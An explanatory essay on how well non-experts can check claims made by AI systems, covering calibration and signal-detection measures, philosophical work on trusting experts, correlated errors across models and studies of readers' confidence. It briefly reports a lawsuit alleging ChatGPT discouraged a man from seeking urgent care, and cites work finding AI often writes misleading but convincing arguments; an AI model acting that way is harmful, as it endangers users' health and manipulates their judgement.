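# How well non-experts can check claims made by AI systems

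## What a human check is and how its reliability is measured

People ask AI systems questions they could not answer themselves, about a symptom, a lease, a tax rule or a line of code. They are non-experts on these questions because they lack the specialist knowledge to settle the claim directly. A surgeon reading about pension law, for example, is a non-expert. A human check is the person's decision to accept or reject the claim after looking at it, with or without tools. Much depends on these decisions. The European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of AI in high-stakes uses, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues point out in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). Outside regulated settings, the person who asked is often the only one who looks at the answer. Researchers who study these checks want to know how many wrong answers people catch and how many right answers they reject.

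The Guardian tested a range of health queries on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries at the top of its search results, and showed the summaries to charities and medical experts. According to Search Engine Journal, one summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could be really dangerous. Google disputes the reporting, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of its overviews are factual and helpful. A patient who reads the advice about high-fat foods has heard similar dietary advice before and doesn't know enough about how pancreatic cancer affects digestion to see that it is wrong.

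### The steps of a check

The patient's check begins when they receive the claim. They form some degree of confidence that it is right, which can be expressed as a probability, such as 80%, and then accept or reject it. Setting the claim aside to ask a doctor counts as rejecting it.

Whether a person accepts an answer depends on the stakes as well as their confidence. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer may use it in a pub quiz but refuse to take a drug based on it. People can also accept an answer without appearing to make a decision. The News International reported in *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) that Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that its chatbot ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in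 the lung. If his allegations are true, he accepted the chatbot's answer by staying at home.

So a check can go wrong in the confidence or in the decision, and researchers have separate measures for each.

### Measuring confidence: calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that turn out to be correct. If a well-calibrated reader gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct. A reader is overconfident when their average confidence is higher than the share of answers that are correct. For example, a reader who is 95% confident on average in a set of answers, 90% of which are correct, is overconfident by five percentage points.

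The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by the confidence they received (70–80%, 80–90% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confₖ − accₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, confₖ is the average confidence in the bin, and accₖ is the share of answers in the bin that are right.

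Suppose a reader gives 95% confidence to 600 answers and 75% to another 400, and 90% of the answers in each group are right. The reader is 5 points overconfident in the first group and 15 points underconfident in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights these gaps by group size and ignores their direction, giving 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. The reader's average confidence is 87%, only three points below the accuracy of 90%, because the two gaps partly cancel in the average. The ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether people were overconfident or underconfident.

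A more serious gap is that a reader can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an AI is right nine times in ten, a reader who has heard this and says "90%" to every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

What is missing is sensitivity, the ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones, which many papers call discrimination. For confidence ratings the common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the chance that the right one received the higher confidence:

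AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the reader's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The reader who always says "90%" ties on every pair and gets 0.5. Someone who gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUC of 1, but is overconfident by about nine points if 90% of the answers are right. A study needs both measures because a reader can do well on one and badly on the other. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both to compare readers' confidence in AI answers with the accuracy of those answers.

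### Measuring decisions: d′ and c

Often checkers give only decisions, without confidence ratings. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, covers this case, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In this framework, every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but some right answers arouse more than some wrong ones. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, and the two curves have the same width. The reader flags (rejects) every answer that arouses more suspicion than some cut-off.

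Two numbers describe such a reader. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from two observed rates. Let H be the share of wrong answers that the reader flags and F the share of right answers that the reader flags. Then

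d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If d′ is zero, the reader flags right and wrong answers at the same rate. A positive c means reluctance to flag and a negative c means readiness. For bell curves of equal width there is also a bridge to the AUC: a d′ of 0.75 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.70.

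Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the same formulas for a work test in which candidates must find errors in an AI's draft. They warn that if a test scores only H, candidates can raise their score by flagging more statements, whether or not they are wrong. Their remedy is to include true but surprising statements alongside the errors and to count false alarms as well.

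An aid to checking might raise d′, which means people have become better at telling right claims from wrong ones. Or it might only lower c, so that they reject more claims, both right and wrong. Anyone who looks only at the wrong answers will mistake this general scepticism for an improvement.

### A thousand answers

Suppose a reader checks 1,000 AI answers, of which 900 are right. That is close to a real figure. The start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times and found AI Overviews correct 91% of the time, up from 85% with an earlier model, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. (Google says the study has "serious holes".)

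In an invented example, a reader flags 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. After a general warning, "AI makes mistakes, be careful", the reader flags 60% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones.

| | Accept everything | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 100) | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Right answers flagged (of 900) | 0 | 90 | 279 |
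| Answers accepted | 1,000 | 880 | 661 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 100 (10%) | 70 (8%) | 40 (6%) |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 84% | 68% |
| d′ | none | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| c | none | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The warning made the reader flag more answers but did not make the reader better at telling right from wrong. Before the warning, d′ was z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76, and afterwards it was z(0.60) − z(0.31) = 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. The criterion fell from 0.90 to 0.12. As a result, the reader caught twice as many errors, and the share of wrong answers among those accepted fell from about 8% to about 6%. However, the reader also flagged 189 more correct answers while catching only 30 more errors, so the share of flags that fell on wrong answers dropped from one in four to fewer than one in five. When a judge instructs jurors to treat an expert's evidence with care, the same question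 arises of whether they judge the evidence better or just believe less of it.

Raw accuracy is unhelpful here because the best score in the table, 90%, comes from accepting every answer, which catches no errors. A more skilled reader, who flags 60% of the wrong answers and still only 10% of the right ones, has twice the earlier reader's d′, about 1.5, but scores only 87%. Flagging is more accurate than accepting everything only if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong, which is hard to achieve when there are nine right answers for every wrong one.

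Was the warning a mistake, then? That depends on what the errors cost. The reader gave up 189 right answers to stop 30 wrong ones, so the trade pays only if letting a wrong answer through does more than 6.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For a drug dose it may well. For a holiday itinerary it probably doesn't. Peh and colleagues give the general rule. The best cut-off is the point where an answer's suspiciousness is β times as likely among wrong answers as among right ones, with

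β = (share right / share wrong) × (value of accepting a right answer + cost of rejecting one) / (value of catching a wrong answer + cost of missing one)

With equal stakes on both sides, the second fraction is 1 and β is 9. A reader with a d′ of 0.76 would then do best to flag fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred, and might as well not check. If wrong answers matter nine times as much, β is 1 and the same reader would do best to flag about 65% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones, close to our readers' rates after the warning. General scepticism can therefore be sensible, but it doesn't make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it harms people who needed the right answers.

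If a reader flags none of the wrong answers, or all of them, z(H) is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also use, replaces H with (wrong answers flagged + 0.5) / (all wrong answers + 1) and adjusts F the same way. With this correction, a policy of accepting every answer gets a d′ of about 0.7, nearly the same as our reader's, only because there are fewer wrong answers than right ones. Peh and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity across several tasks. Looking at the raw counts also helps.

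### Confidence in what?

Studies report figures for "confidence" or "trust" that refer to quite different things.

Confidence in the machine is a belief about its general record. Many people are fairly realistic about that record. In the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often, and only 2% said it never does. Confidence in one answer is the probability that this particular answer is right, which is what Steyvers and colleagues asked for. Someone can judge the general record accurately and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. This is true of the reader who says "90%" every time, and of a patient who agrees that AI makes mistakes but misses the one about high-fat foods.

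A person's confidence in their own verdict can differ from the probability they give that the AI's answer is right. Someone who judges the answer to be right can use the same number for both, but someone who rejects it cannot. For example, a patient who gives an AI summary a 70% chance of being right, but calls the clinic anyway, has rejected the summary while being only 30% confident that it is wrong. A high average "confidence" among people who reject AI answers could therefore mean that they are sure the answers are wrong, or that they think the answers are probably right and prefer to be safe. Readers need the questionnaire's wording to tell which.

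Trust scales measure a person's attitude toward a system, not what the person does to check its claims. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice in decisions. They point out that people may express high trust in a system because it agrees with them, and sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. In both cases, their level of trust doesn't show whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

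### What experiments record, and what they miss

The most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 experiments, is the accuracy of the final decision, which has the weakness already described. Eight experiments counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they switched to its answer. Agreement is hard to interpret even when the AI is right, because the person may have held the same view all along. For this reason, in 20 of the 22 experiments the person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own.

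This yields two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Ten experiments reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance.

Both measures are needed to see what people are doing. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, from dermatologists looking at skin lesions to crowd workers judging hotel reviews. When people were right and the AI wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI correctly contradicted them, they took its answer only 34% of the time. In the terms used above, H is 0.80 and F is 0.66, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of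 about −0.63. (Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as the hit, so in their paper the sign of c is reversed.) People mostly rejected advice they disagreed with, whether or not it was correct, so the 80% figure alone would overstate how well they check. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so rejecting its advice this often caused more errors than it prevented.

I would not, however, expect every non-expert to be this stubborn.

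Unlike the pancreatic cancer patient, the people in these datasets had their own answer to defend. A procedure that makes people guess before they see the AI's answer gives them an initial answer that many non-experts never form.

Of the 22 experiments, 13 report overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Only eight report the opposite failure, rejecting an answer that is right. In the example of the thousand answers, overreliance fell from 70% to 40% with no gain in sensitivity, so a drop in overreliance alone doesn't show whether people have become better at judging answers or just more sceptical of all of them. Overreliance is also calculated in more than one way. The older usage that Raees and Papangelis describe counts every accepted wrong answer. The formula in their appendix counts only the cases in which someone gave up a right answer for the AI's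 wrong one, as a share of all cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

All of these measures need a known right answer, so most of the experiments use classification tasks with a fixed solution, such as deciding whether a hotel review is genuine. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no such solution. A page of medical advice can contain four correct sentences and a wrong one, and omit what matters most. People can also dispute whether an answer was wrong, as Google's complaint about incomplete screenshots shows.

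The settings are artificial in other ways. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, which suits a question about non-experts, but many gave them tasks in which they had no stake. Seven used a simulated AI. Most measured one-off encounters, although people's trust in a system may rise or fall as they use it every day.

The share of wrong answers matters most for interpreting the results. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions across the whole range of the models' own confidence, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Experimenters have good reason to do this, since a study with few errors provides little evidence about how well people catch them. But the share of errors changes the effect of a warning. If half of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example were wrong and the flagging rates stayed the same, the reader would decide correctly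 60% of the time before the warning and 64.5% after it. The warning would therefore raise accuracy by 4.5 points in the laboratory, although it lowered accuracy by 16 points in ordinary use, where one answer in ten was wrong. The flagging rates may not stay the same, however, because people who find errors in half the answers have good reason to become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

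## What a person without expertise can go on

Every measure of how well people check claims requires the correct answers, which the person checking doesn't have. A patient with pancreatic cancer who reads that she should avoid high-fat foods can't compare the advice with the medical facts. She has to rely on cues such as how the advice reads, who gives it and whether other sources agree. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such cues can give a layperson good reason to believe an expert.

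### Believing on someone else's word

The philosopher John Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburettor and that relativity physics is correct, but he doesn't have the evidence for any of these beliefs. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he asks whether that makes him irrational.

Suppose A has good evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think A's belief is well founded. Hardwig argues that B is then rational to believe the claim too, even if B has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge A's evidence and might not understand it. Anyone who denies this has to say that most beliefs in a complex society are irrational, and that people become less rational as their society learns more.

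A layperson's reasons for believing an expert are all about the expert, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. If the expert relies on someone else, the chain has to end with a person who holds the evidence. Hardwig concludes that a patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his illness. He may raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether they are good. Hardwig allows one large exception, which is that a layperson may refuse to defer when there is reason to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the matter or is covering for colleagues. If experts disagree and the layperson can't rank them, he must suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis.

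Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knower in such cases is the whole community.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to Hardwig's description of the layperson's trust as "blind". He takes the case that Hardwig found hardest, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other and has no usable opinions of her own on the subject. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might still give her a reason to believe one of them:

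1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the two by further experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. the interests and biases of each
5. their track records

An argument can help the novice in two ways. She has *direct* justification if she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This is rare, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone with expertise can tell whether they are true. *Indirect* justification comes from how the argument went. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more, and so is more likely to be right, even if she can't judge any of the points herself. Goldman also considers quick, smooth replies as a sign of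 mastery, but calls them problematic because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

Agreement among experts seems easier to use. If one expert believes a claim and then a second expert says the same, the novice ought to become surer. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory that she sometimes shouldn't. Write X(H) for "expert X believes claim H". The weight of X's opinion is the ratio

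R₁ = P(X(H) | H is true) / P(X(H) | H is false)

and the novice multiplies her odds on H by it. When Y agrees, the weight of the two opinions together is

R₂ = R₁ × P(Y(H) | X(H), H is true) / P(Y(H) | X(H), H is false)

Suppose Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes. Both probabilities in the new fraction are then 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X when X is right and when X is wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X's true beliefs than with X's false ones. It can still count if Y has heard all of X's reasons, as long as Y examined them and might have rejected them.

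The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how two experts formed their views may assume they formed them independently. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field very often learn from the same third parties.

A source's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

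Track record may be the best source of the five. A novice who can't judge an answer when it is given can sometimes check it later because, as Goldman points out, some claims are esoteric only for a while. Hardly anyone can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everybody there will know on the day itself. A novice can test a mechanic's diagnosis in the same way, by seeing whether the car runs afterwards. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that the novice doesn't, and can then vouch for other experts.

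### Brewer's argument about judges and juries

Courts have long had this problem. In 1901, as *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* recalls, Judge Learned Hand asked how jurors could choose between two experts when the court had called the experts precisely because jurors lack the knowledge. Brewer (1998), in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*, argues that in an important class of cases they can't. His argument runs roughly as follows:

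1. A verdict is legitimate only if the judge or jury reached its factual conclusions in a non-arbitrary way. Brewer calls this requirement intellectual due process.
2. When scientific experts contradict each other, the judge or jury has to decide which of them to believe.
3. To decide by weighing the science, they would need to understand the aims and methods of science, and non-experts don't.
4. They therefore rely on outward signs of expertise.
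5. If the experts are sincere and have roughly equal credentials, these signs give no good reason to prefer either one.
6. The choice between the experts is then arbitrary, and a verdict that depends on it has no legal justification.

*Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) retraces Brewer's argument that non-experts can't rely on the usual signs of expertise. They can look for lapses in general rationality, such as self-contradiction, but only a small share of an expert's lapses will be obvious enough for them to notice. A confident manner has no particular connection with being right. It is even less useful where people pay for it, as Goldman notes, citing Brewer, and lawyers do pay for persuasive witnesses. Credentials lead to a regress, because a novice has to ask more experts which institutions deserve trust. Opposing experts also often have equally good credentials. In Dillon's example,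 adapted from a case that reached the US Supreme Court, an electrician who smokes heavily blames his lung cancer on industrial chemicals, and two tenured professors of medicine support him. If two equally qualified professors read the same studies and disagree, comparing credentials doesn't help the jury decide whom to believe.

Brewer concludes that in such cases a non-expert will on average do no better than a coin toss, which amounts to a sensitivity of zero. Intellectual due process concerns how the court reached its verdict, so a verdict that is right by luck is still illegitimate. Judges may do little better than jurors. Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, argues that many US judges neglect the science when they decide which expert evidence to admit, and as a result exclude some uncontroversial evidence and let in some with no scientific basis.

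One reply is that the argument covers fewer cases than it seems to. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, agrees that no single criterion will tell a non-expert whom to believe in every case, but thinks none is needed, since different signs are reliable for different kinds of testimony. Goldman also lists the experts' interests, their track records and the number of experts on each side, which are missing from Dillon's account of the signs Brewer considers. These replies help when some sign favours one expert, but not when the signs are evenly balanced or unavailable. Goldman concedes, for example, that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record. Dillon thinks that ordinary markers such as degrees and university posts stop the regress well enough in practice.

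In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng proposes that courts ask jurors whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, rather than whether the drug actually causes it. Laypeople are better placed to answer the first question, although the rule is harder to apply when scientists are divided or when it is unclear who belongs to the relevant community.

Brewer would give the decision to people with both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon objects that nobody can be trained in every science that comes before a court, and proposes a permanent staff of scientists so that the court as an institution has the knowledge. This is close to Hardwig's idea that a community can know something that none of its members knows. Dillon's proposal offers little to a person alone with a chatbot. The philosophers' argument can't establish whether jurors really do no better than a coin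 toss, which is a question for the jury experiments.

### The five sources when the speaker is an AI system

Goldman's novice hears from two experts who disagree, but someone who asks an AI system usually hears one answer and no opposing view, which weakens several of the five sources of evidence. Credentials, interests and track record help a novice choose between two people, but they stay much the same across all of one AI system's answers on a subject. They can help a reader judge how far to trust the system, and so how readily to reject its answers, but not which answers are wrong. Any gain in sensitivity has to come from evidence that differs between answers, mainly the argument and the agreement of others.

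**Arguments.** A detailed, well-organised argument from a person is some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to produce without any. An AI system can produce one on request for almost any conclusion. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI often outdid people at writing misleading but convincing arguments. Fluency is therefore even weaker evidence of knowledge in an AI system than in a well-coached witness. Goldman's better sign is that one side answers the other's objections. This requires an opposing side, which researchers have tried to supply by making two AI systems debate.

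A person without expertise can still have direct justification for believing some claims. A tenant can look up whether the lease contains the clause that the AI quotes, and a programmer can run the code. Readers can also look for contradictions, which requires no expertise. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did this systematically by giving AI models pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, and checking whether a model accepted both. When two models both accept both claims, each must have accepted the false one, which can be seen without an answer key. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, these contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted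 the false claim but at least one rejected the true one, so there was no shared contradiction to find. Brewer's pessimism about spotting lapses in rationality seems a little too strong here, though looking for contradictions still misses errors that are consistent.

**Agreement.** Asking a second AI system is easy, and it is the closest thing to consulting another expert. How much it helps depends on whether the second system tends to be right where the first is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models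 from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the two best systems available are less likely to give independent opinions.

Random choice is too low a baseline for how often models would agree on a wrong answer, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent thinkers too. The cause matters less to a novice than the result, which is that two answers agree and both are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in a legal test, where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. So most of the time when the majority was wrong,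 some model was right, but a person who knew no Colombian law had no way to tell which.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

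Some researchers convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent opinions. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models sorting software packages were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. Reading this number as a measure of shared error would overstate how often the models err together, because it is based on how often they gave the same verdict, right or wrong. Five perfect models would always agree, so they would count as one. Goldman's calculation shows that a better measure is how much more often the second model agrees with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong.

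Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that separates the two things that matter. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose that each model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that half of all claims are true. A reader believes a claim only if both models accept it. Assuming the same correlation for true claims as for false ones, the second model adds this much:

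| Second model | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Chance that an accepted claim is true | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a copy of the first | 20% | 90% | 82% | 2.12 |
| Correlation 0.36 | 9.8% | 84% | 90% | 2.30 |
| Correlation 0.26 | 8.2% | 83% | 91% | 2.36 |
| Independent errors | 4% | 81% | 95% | 2.63 |

The two middle correlations were measured by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A second model from a different developer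 is still worth asking, and a disagreement is always informative because at least one of the two must be wrong. But choosing a more accurate second model helps more than choosing one from a different developer.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to agreement, and reports that consensus across models can beat a specialised method for picking out correct reasoning. It gives the same explanation as Goldman, that combining models helps to the extent that their errors differ. In some cases every model gives the same wrong answer, and polling them can't reveal the error.

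**Appraisal by others.** AI systems' exam results and leaderboard positions are credentials of a sort. When another AI system does the grading, Brewer's regress returns, and researchers can measure it. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to judge other models, treating its answers as correct. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones. The overrating occurred because the judge marked errors as right whenever it made the same ones, and it was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

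**Interests and biases.** Hardwig lets a layperson refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the matter. The companies that sell AI systems all want people to keep using them, so that shared interest gives a novice little reason to prefer one system to another. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do if all the human experts may be biased, or if she can't tell which ones are. He suspects that this is the usual situation. A novice can still learn something from interests that vary with the question, such as a shop's interest when its chatbot advises a customer on whether he is entitled to a refund.

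An AI system's **track record** is easier to check than that of most human experts, because researchers can put thousands of questions to the system and publish the score. Users can also keep their own records. But a surgeon might test a chatbot on surgery, find it excellent and then ask it about her pension. She wouldn't expect a human colleague's skill in surgery to extend to pension law, but the chatbot answers both questions in the same assured style. Goldman's reasoning doesn't support trusting it on pensions, because he treats success in a field as evidence of knowledge of that field.

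In a related study by Gorbett and colleagues, signs of error in one area were a poor guide to error in another. They trained a detector to spot false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kinds of question it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

Users can judge an AI system by its past answers only if they can see how those answers turned out. When code fails to run, the user sees the error within seconds. But a patient who cuts out fat on the system's advice may lose weight for many reasons, so she can't tell from her own case whether the advice was wrong. Developers also replace their models, so a user's past experience may be with an older model than the one now answering.

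### What a label does to people's judgement

Goldman thinks a hearer should consider who is speaking, and a mathematical claim from a professor deserves more trust than the same claim from a nine-year-old. But the speaker's identity should matter much less when the whole argument is written out and judging it takes no special knowledge. Nahar and colleagues tested whether people in that situation judge the argument or its author.

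The researchers recruited 510 adults in the United States in January 2026 and kept 505 after removing people who did not finish or who failed attention checks. Participants began with a short introduction to logical fallacies. Each person then read 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma or an appeal to tradition, and rated the logic of each comment on a five-point scale. One group read that a human had written the comments, and another read that an AI had. Two groups saw mixed labels, "human with AI assistance" or "AI with human assistance", and the last group saw no label. The comments came from the same pool in every group, and people had actually written all of them with AI assistance.

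| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy received about the same rating under every label, 3.84 on average. The human label raised ratings only for comments with a fallacy, which shrank the gap between good and bad arguments from about 1.4 points to about half a point. That looks like a loss of sensitivity, although a gap between averages is not the same as d′. The AI label brought no improvement over having no label, so knowing that a text comes from an AI may spare readers the harm of the human label, but it does not make them better at judging arguments.

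Nahar and colleagues gave three AI models the same comments and labels, and the models' ratings hardly changed with the label. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated good arguments 1.24 points higher than bad ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points higher and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.66 points higher. All three gaps were smaller than the gap among people who saw no label.

The comments were about fairly neutral news, and anyone could in principle have found any fallacy by reading closely. People may react differently to labels on medical or legal claims, where close reading is not enough and the source is one of the few things they have to go on. In this experiment, participants who saw the label "human" or "human with AI assistance" trusted the commenter more than the others did. They also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they read less critically. Participants' confidence in their own ratings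 was similarly high under every label, whether or not the comment contained a fallacy, so they could not use it to tell whether they had missed one.

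## How confident people are in AI answers, and whether that confidence tracks the truth

In the experiment on labels, people felt about as sure of their ratings when a comment contained a fallacy as when it did not. In a 2025 study in Nature Machine Intelligence, Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the same is true of factual answers from an AI system, and also measured the AI's internal confidence in each answer.

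### Readers' confidence and the model's own

The researchers recruited 301 adults in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions. Some participants got multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and others got trivia questions with short answers. Each question came with an AI system's answer and explanation, and participants estimated the probability that the answer was correct. People without specialist knowledge do little better than chance on these multiple-choice questions, so most participants had little except the explanation to help them judge the answer.

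A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its internal confidence. When the model picks option C on a multiple-choice question, they can see how much probability it gave to C compared with A, B and D. For the trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". People who use chatbots don't normally see these numbers.

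In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models write by default.

| Model | Questions | AUC of readers' confidence | AUC of the model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. Their d′ was between 0.3 and 0.4 under the simple bell-curve model of signal detection, compared with about 1 for the models.

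Readers were also badly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. Their expected calibration error for GPT-3.5 was about 0.29, and it was no lower among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. That group's AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of the overconfidence comes from the choice of questions, since the models answered only about half of them correctly and participants had little reason to expect that. The choice of questions affects the AUC less.

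### The effects of length and wording

The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had altered. The researchers made nine versions by telling the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to explain at length, briefly or not at all. Depending on the model, the median long explanation had 64 to 115 words and the median short one had 24 to 34. The version without reasoning had about nine.

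Readers were less confident in answers that said "I am not sure" and more confident in answers that said "I am sure", for every model and both kinds of question. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no reasoning, which is no real difference. Longer explanations therefore had the opposite effect to a general warning, making people readier to believe every answer.

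Both AUCs are lower than those in the first experiment, probably because the researchers spread the three wordings evenly over the questions. An answer could therefore sound confident even when the model had given it a low probability.

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed their existing responses, keeping only those that said "I am not sure" when internal confidence was low, "I am somewhat sure" when it was medium and "I am sure" when it was high. For all three models, readers' calibration error was lower and their AUC was higher with these responses than with the default explanations. Accurate hedging therefore made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which extra length had not done. But this hedging only conveys the model's own estimate, so it can't expose an error the model is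 confident about.

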